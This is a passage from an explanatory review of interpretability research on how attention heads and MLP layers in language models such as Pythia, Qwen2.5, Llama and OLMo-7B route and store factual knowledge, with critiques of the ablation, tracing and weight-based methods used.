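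To do this, the head needs information about which cities belong to which countries, the kind of association that Geva and colleagues found in OV circuits. Here the association affects where the head reads instead of what it writes. The study doesn't establish what the head writes after attending to the foreign city, or whether that changes the next word. The head could help the model detect a false statement, but this hasn't been tested.

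The pattern was much less consistent on ordinary text. The head was active on some texts that had nothing to do with places, and on others that contained only places from the same region, with no odd one out. The team thinks suppression explains only part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure is therefore strong evidence about one kind of sentence, but little evidence of how often the head behaves this way elsewhere.

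The team were able to explain the attention from "Ivory" to "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, before the sentence with "a". In the QK attribution, the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". When the team replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It fell to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and to a median of 0.27 with the other 51 African countries they tried.

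These results fit the idea that the head suppresses matching pairs, but that idea doesn't explain why the head attended to "a" about three times as strongly from "Ivory" as from a typical replacement, when nearly all of the replacements were just as foreign to Zambia. The roles are also reversed here, with the foreign country attending to something that fits the text, whereas in the test sentences the country attends to the city that doesn't fit.

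The word "a" has no connection to Zambia, so something must have placed the feature there. The team ranked all the heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head reads. This is key composition, as in the induction heads, but here the earlier head moves information from the name of a charity to a common word. An attention map would show the later head linking the Ivory Coast to "a", but not the Zambian features it reads there.

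### Finding capital heads from weights alone

A sample of text, however large, can miss a job that a head does only rarely. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this problem by working from the weights without running the model. Their method, MAPS, resembles the test for stored mappings that Geva and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL, but it scores a head's output for token s with the unembedding matrix U instead of the tokens' starting vectors:

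scores for token s = U O V eₛ

For "France", a head that writes capitals should rank "Paris" near the top. In all but the largest of the six models they tested, Elhelo and Geva first passed the starting vector through the first MLP layer, which brings it a little closer to what a later head would receive. They then measured how well a head fits a relation, such as country to capital:

relation score = pairs with the right answer among the top k tokens / all pairs

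For capitals, k is 10 in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and 25 in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Pythia's list has 32 single-token country-capital pairs, so a head needs to get only five right. Pythia 12B has 31 heads that meet this threshold for capitals, GPT-2 XL has 60 and Llama 3.1 8B has five. The best head scores 97% in Pythia 12B and 49% in Llama 3.1 8B.

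To check whether a 15% threshold was too low, Elhelo and Geva compared the heads with random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any of the 20 relations tested. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 real heads. The threshold therefore identifies heads that learned something in training, even if many of them give the right capital for only a few countries.

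They also compared the scores with what the heads output when the model runs. On prompts such as "This is a document about England", the correlation for capitals in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.85, whether a head could attend to the whole prompt or only to the country's name. For the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt, so the weights are less reliable for predicting what some heads do in context.

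Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position and tested whether the model could still complete prompts like "The capital of France is". For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and tested the model on control tasks that used other relations. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy.

| Relation | All heads | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, all heads | Control tasks, without relation heads |
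|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

For capitals, this is unusually clean evidence that a function read from the weights matters to the model's answers. But the team removed up to 150 heads at a time and included heads with any score above zero, so the result doesn't show that each of the 31 capital heads is necessary. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger" from "big", also lowered accuracy on other tasks by 29 percentage points. In the Llama models, removing relation heads often did less damage.

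MAPS can also identify heads that suppress an answer, by checking which tokens' scores each head lowers most. Five heads in Pythia 12B suppress the capital of the country given as input, so a head whose weights connect France to Paris can still make "Paris" less likely.

Many heads implement more than one relation. Elhelo and Geva sorted their relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple procedures such as copying. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL covered more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. This seems to conflict with *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, which suggests that heads in larger models take on more functions. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, can't settle the question because they tested only 20 relations between single tokens, which don't include functions such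 as joining "1" to "776" or measuring the width of a line.

### What "capital head" can mean

In Elhelo and Geva's work, a capital head is one whose OV circuit turns some countries into their capitals. Their method, MAPS, leaves out the QK circuit, so it doesn't measure when the head attends to a country. A head could have a perfect score and rarely apply the mapping to ordinary text. MAPS would also miss the way the head in Haiku separates French cities from foreign ones, because the head does this in its QK circuit.

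An earlier study ran GPT-2 Medium on a task and found heads that it called "capital heads". MAPS recognised them as mapping countries to capitals, but found that every one of them had other functions too. It also identified 46 other heads in that model that the task had not revealed, with functions similar to those already known. These 46 heads may contribute to related tasks or serve as backups, but their weights alone can't show which.

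A single head may not be the right unit to assign a job to. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer in which each feature could move between words through a combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. This suggests that heads share jobs, although Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

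*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to sorting heads under separate names because the names hide how heads relate to one another. A less drastic response is to state the evidence for each name. "Capital head" can mean that a head's weights map a certain share of countries to their capitals, or that removing the head makes capitals less likely on certain prompts. Calling this the head's main function would require evidence from ordinary text, where few sentences require the model to predict a capital.

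Anthropic's interpretability team, which built HeadVis, no longer mainly aims for complete descriptions of this kind. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from trying to explain networks fully to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

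## Whether other models route facts the same way

Most of the evidence that early MLP layers load facts onto the subject comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main tests on 17 models and found an exception in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, where early attention layers seemed to matter more than MLP layers at the last subject token.

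The main comparison covers GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a small DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made the last by further training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1 model, a process called distillation.

### Restoring, severing and knockout

Choe and colleagues ran three tests at the last subject token, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly:

- Restoring is causal tracing, with the clean attention or MLP outputs put back into the noisy run.
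- Severing is the follow-up test that Meng and colleagues used, which restores the subject's whole vector but holds either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values.
- Knockout adapts the enrichment test by Geva and colleagues. It sets the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and checks how many of the top 50 tokens still relate to the subject. Here a token counts even if it is only close in meaning to a word from the Wikipedia text, so "painting" can match "art".

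As expected, restoring had its largest effects in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama. In Qwen and the DeepSeek model, restoring early attention had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Severing did not show this difference between the models. The table gives the share of the restored vector's effect that disappeared when the team severed the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated.

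| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek, distilled onto Qwen | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates the role of attention. Information blocked in one attention layer can take another route, but an MLP layer works on each token alone, so information blocked there cannot. They therefore give more weight to the knockout results. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, blocking early MLP layers caused the large drop, but in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, blocking early attention also caused a large drop.

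The results from restoring and severing could also both be right. Severing starts from a restored vector that already identifies the subject, so attention may have little left to add. Restoring attention in a noisy run could bring back the subject's identity, which the MLP layers could then use to look up the facts. If so, early attention in Qwen helps to identify the subject but doesn't store what the model knows about it. Knockout can't rule this out, because an MLP layer that never receives the subject's name can't look up facts about the subject.

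The most obvious version of this explanation is that Qwen's early attention joins the tokens of a name, as Pythia's does. Choe and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference between the families remained. But attention could still carry the identity of a one-token subject, because a head can also read its own position.

The division between families also has exceptions. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large too. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoring attention had no clear effect, but blocking it caused a clear drop. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama, which suggests that distillation mostly preserves the original pattern.

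Independent tracing studies suggest a smaller difference between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that early MLP layers at the last subject token were the main site in both, though early attention also played a secondary role in Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both attention and MLP layers had effects at the subject in every language model it tested.

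Choe and colleagues suggest that methods for editing facts should target attention in Qwen. But in the study of diffusion models, edits to MLP layers 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B changed all 500 test facts. This removes much of the practical reason to edit attention, though it doesn't prove that these layers store the facts, since edits can succeed where tracing shows little effect.

### Heads that share keys and values

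Qwen2.5 also differs from Pythia in the design of its attention heads. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own Q, K, V and O matrices. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one K and one V. For head h in group g, the calculation becomes:

score(i, j) = (Qₕ xᵢ) · (K_g xⱼ) / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × Oₕ V_g xⱼ

Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory, because a model stores them for all earlier tokens while it generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set. These six can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, and they can produce different outputs because their O matrices differ. But if a researcher sets the shared values to zero, all six heads stop contributing.

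Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates a model's circuits in very few heads. Venkatesh compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on 493 facts from ten areas, such as geography, science and sport, all with one-token answers, and removes heads one at a time, in greedy order, until the model loses 80% of its accuracy.

Venkatesh ran the test on the facts each model recalled, and again on only the facts that every model in its family recalled (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen).

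| Model | Heads in the model | Ablations needed, model's own facts | Ablations needed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 1 |

On shared facts, Pythia needed 50 to 135 ablations and Qwen needed one. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. If so, large models with shared keys and values, including many in commercial use, could be easier to study than researchers expect.

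### What one ablation removes

The counts for the two families use different units. An ablation in Pythia removes one head, while an ablation in Qwen removes a set of values shared by six or seven heads, which disables all of them. Another study of Qwen, *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), counts query heads.

Whether ablations are counted by heads or by shared sets matters most for induction, which Venkatesh also tested. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations, and the two larger Qwen models needed six each. But six shared sets can serve up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference could disappear if heads were counted in both families. For factual recall, a large gap would remain on shared facts (six or seven heads compared with at least 50).

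That gap also depends on which facts the test uses. Pythia-6.9B needed only four ablations when tested on facts it knew itself, and removing the heads of layer 16 alone reduced its accuracy to zero. A model with standard attention can therefore have a bottleneck too. Pythia-160M, however, lost 80% of its accuracy only after 135 of its 144 heads were removed, so the test hardly identifies a circuit in that model.

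### A recall circuit or general damage?

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads are in layer 0, the first layer. Removing the heads there cut accuracy by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. This is an odd place for a circuit that recalls facts, because in other models the heads that extract the answer from the subject are mostly in the upper layers.

Heads in the first layer often do work that every later layer depends on. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that first-layer attention in GPT-2 favours nearby, related tokens, which helps join pieces of words. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) trained a small four-layer model and zeroed the output of one head at a time. Once the model had learned its task, every first-layer head was critical because they read the input.

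Venkatesh's results suggest that something similar happened in Qwen. In both larger models, the group of layer 0 heads that mattered most for facts also mattered most for choosing between two names. Recalling the capital of France and choosing between Mary and John require different information, so the simplest explanation is that removing this group damages processing in general. That would also explain why the same heads mattered for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh presents as a sign of a stable circuit.

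In the study's controls, removing heads in other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't hurt accuracy, so zeroing a head's values doesn't by itself cause the collapse. But this doesn't show that the layer 0 heads are specific to recall. A better control would be to remove those same heads and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If it can no longer do that, the loss of factual accuracy is little evidence of how the model routes facts.

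The Pythia and Qwen families seem to differ, though the difference isn't about recall. On shared facts, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B lost no more than 30% of their accuracy when all the heads in any one layer were removed, so neither depends on its first attention layer as heavily as the larger Qwen models do.

The paper gives conflicting counts of how many ablations it takes to break the circuit in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen model. Its table lists one, but its text gives both one, as for all three Qwen models, and eight. Removing all the model's layer 0 heads cut accuracy by only 36.4%, and its most important head is in layer 4. Venkatesh describes a sudden transition from eight ablations to one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, only the location of the critical heads changes. In either case, three models are too few to show a threshold.

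### Does sharing keys and values cause the difference?

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, training methods and tokenizers. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values.

The Llama 3 models that Choe and colleagues tested also share keys and values, yet on the restoring test they resembled GPT-2 more than Qwen. Grouped-query attention alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern Choe and colleagues found. The width of the MLP layers, the number of heads and the size of the vocabulary didn't consistently predict whether early attention mattered either. Running the same ablations on Llama would help to show whether grouped-query attention explains Venkatesh's result. A single bottleneck for facts would in any case be hard to reconcile with the alternative paths that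 Hochman and colleagues found for most facts in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Venkatesh also used different forms of prompt, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. The form of a prompt can matter a lot. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M on invented facts written as "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". A comparison between model families therefore needs to use the same form of prompt for both.

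### Attention circuits that form before the facts

Training could explain some of these differences, because learning to route facts may be separate from learning the facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on new wordings about the same people, so it couldn't succeed by repeating sentences it had seen.

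The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, such as which cities occur often as birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible from these frequencies alone. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the heads that predict an attribute gradually paid more attention to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this shift makes learning the facts possible. When a model wrongly predicts someone's birthplace, training sends an error signal backwards along the connections that produced the prediction. If the heads attend mostly to "was born in", little of that signal reaches the MLP layers at the name, where the model needs to store the fact.

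They tested this explanation by transferring attention patterns between models:

1. Train a reference model and save copies of it at different stages.
2. Start training a new model from scratch, but replace its attention patterns with those of one saved copy.
3. Compare how quickly the new model learns the facts with patterns from each stage.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they put more weight on the words for the attribute than on the name. These results are good evidence that the plateau lasts until the model learns which words to attend to. Recurrent networks without attention also had a plateau, so the bottleneck may be moving information between words in general.

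Repeating some people more often than others during training shortened the plateau, but too much repetition led to overfitting. Training first on a small group and then on everyone increased the model's final knowledge. This suggests that once the attention circuit exists, the model can use it for people introduced later.

Zucchet and colleagues found further support for this division of labour when they trained the finished model on facts about new people. It quickly lost many of the facts it had learned about the original people, but its attention patterns barely changed. A small network with no attention forgot in the same way, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers. The heads could apparently still find a person's name after the facts stored for it had been corrupted.

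Jang and colleagues found that a model can also learn how to answer a form of prompt before it learns the facts. They first trained one copy of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals written in five forms, including "Capital of A: B", and a second copy on the same capitals written only as statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training, the copy trained on five forms gave the right new capital 97.7% of the time, and the other copy never did.

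When Jang and colleagues replaced the second copy's vector just before the answer with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. The second copy therefore already contained the missing facts but failed to retrieve them at the last position. The experiment doesn't identify the heads involved.

### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

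In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 training snapshots and the final version of a full-sized model, OLMo-7B, using 160 facts that the final model recalls well. For each token the model predicted, they traced back through the network and kept only the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

Each of the 1,024 heads was assigned the broadest role that fitted. General heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentences, while entity heads contribute mainly to subjects and answers. Relation heads contribute to the answers for one relation, such as capitals, and fact-specific heads contribute to the answer for a single fact. The remaining heads count as inactive on these prompts.

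| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |

The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. Most early ones were general, and more specialised heads appeared later. When fact-specific heads changed roles, they most often became inactive or turned into relation heads.

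To compare a snapshot with the final model, Hakimi and colleagues measured how far the sets of heads with a given role overlap:

overlap = heads with the role in both / heads with the role in either

General heads overlapped strongly with those in the final model throughout training. For fact-specific heads, the overlap was only about 0.2 even at the last snapshot before the end, which means that two sets of equal size would share a third of their members. But that snapshot came after 838 billion of the 2.7 trillion training tokens, so the heads could still change over more than two thirds of training.

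The turnover resembles the change of leading head that Yao and colleagues found for verb agreement, but the evidence for it is less direct because Hakimi and colleagues traced contributions without intervening on the heads. A head close to the threshold can also change roles when its contribution changes only slightly, though Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends.

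MLP layers changed roles less often and mostly stayed general. The method may partly explain this, because it used a much higher threshold for MLP layers and treated each layer of thousands of neurons as a single component. Individual neurons could have changed roles without changing the layer's label.

OLMo-7B reached 80% accuracy on a group of mostly location facts after about 104 billion tokens, but needed 293 billion for facts whose answers are people's names. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to facts about people being more complex. Frequency could also explain it, since the subjects and answers in the location group appeared about 46 times as often in the text the researchers searched.
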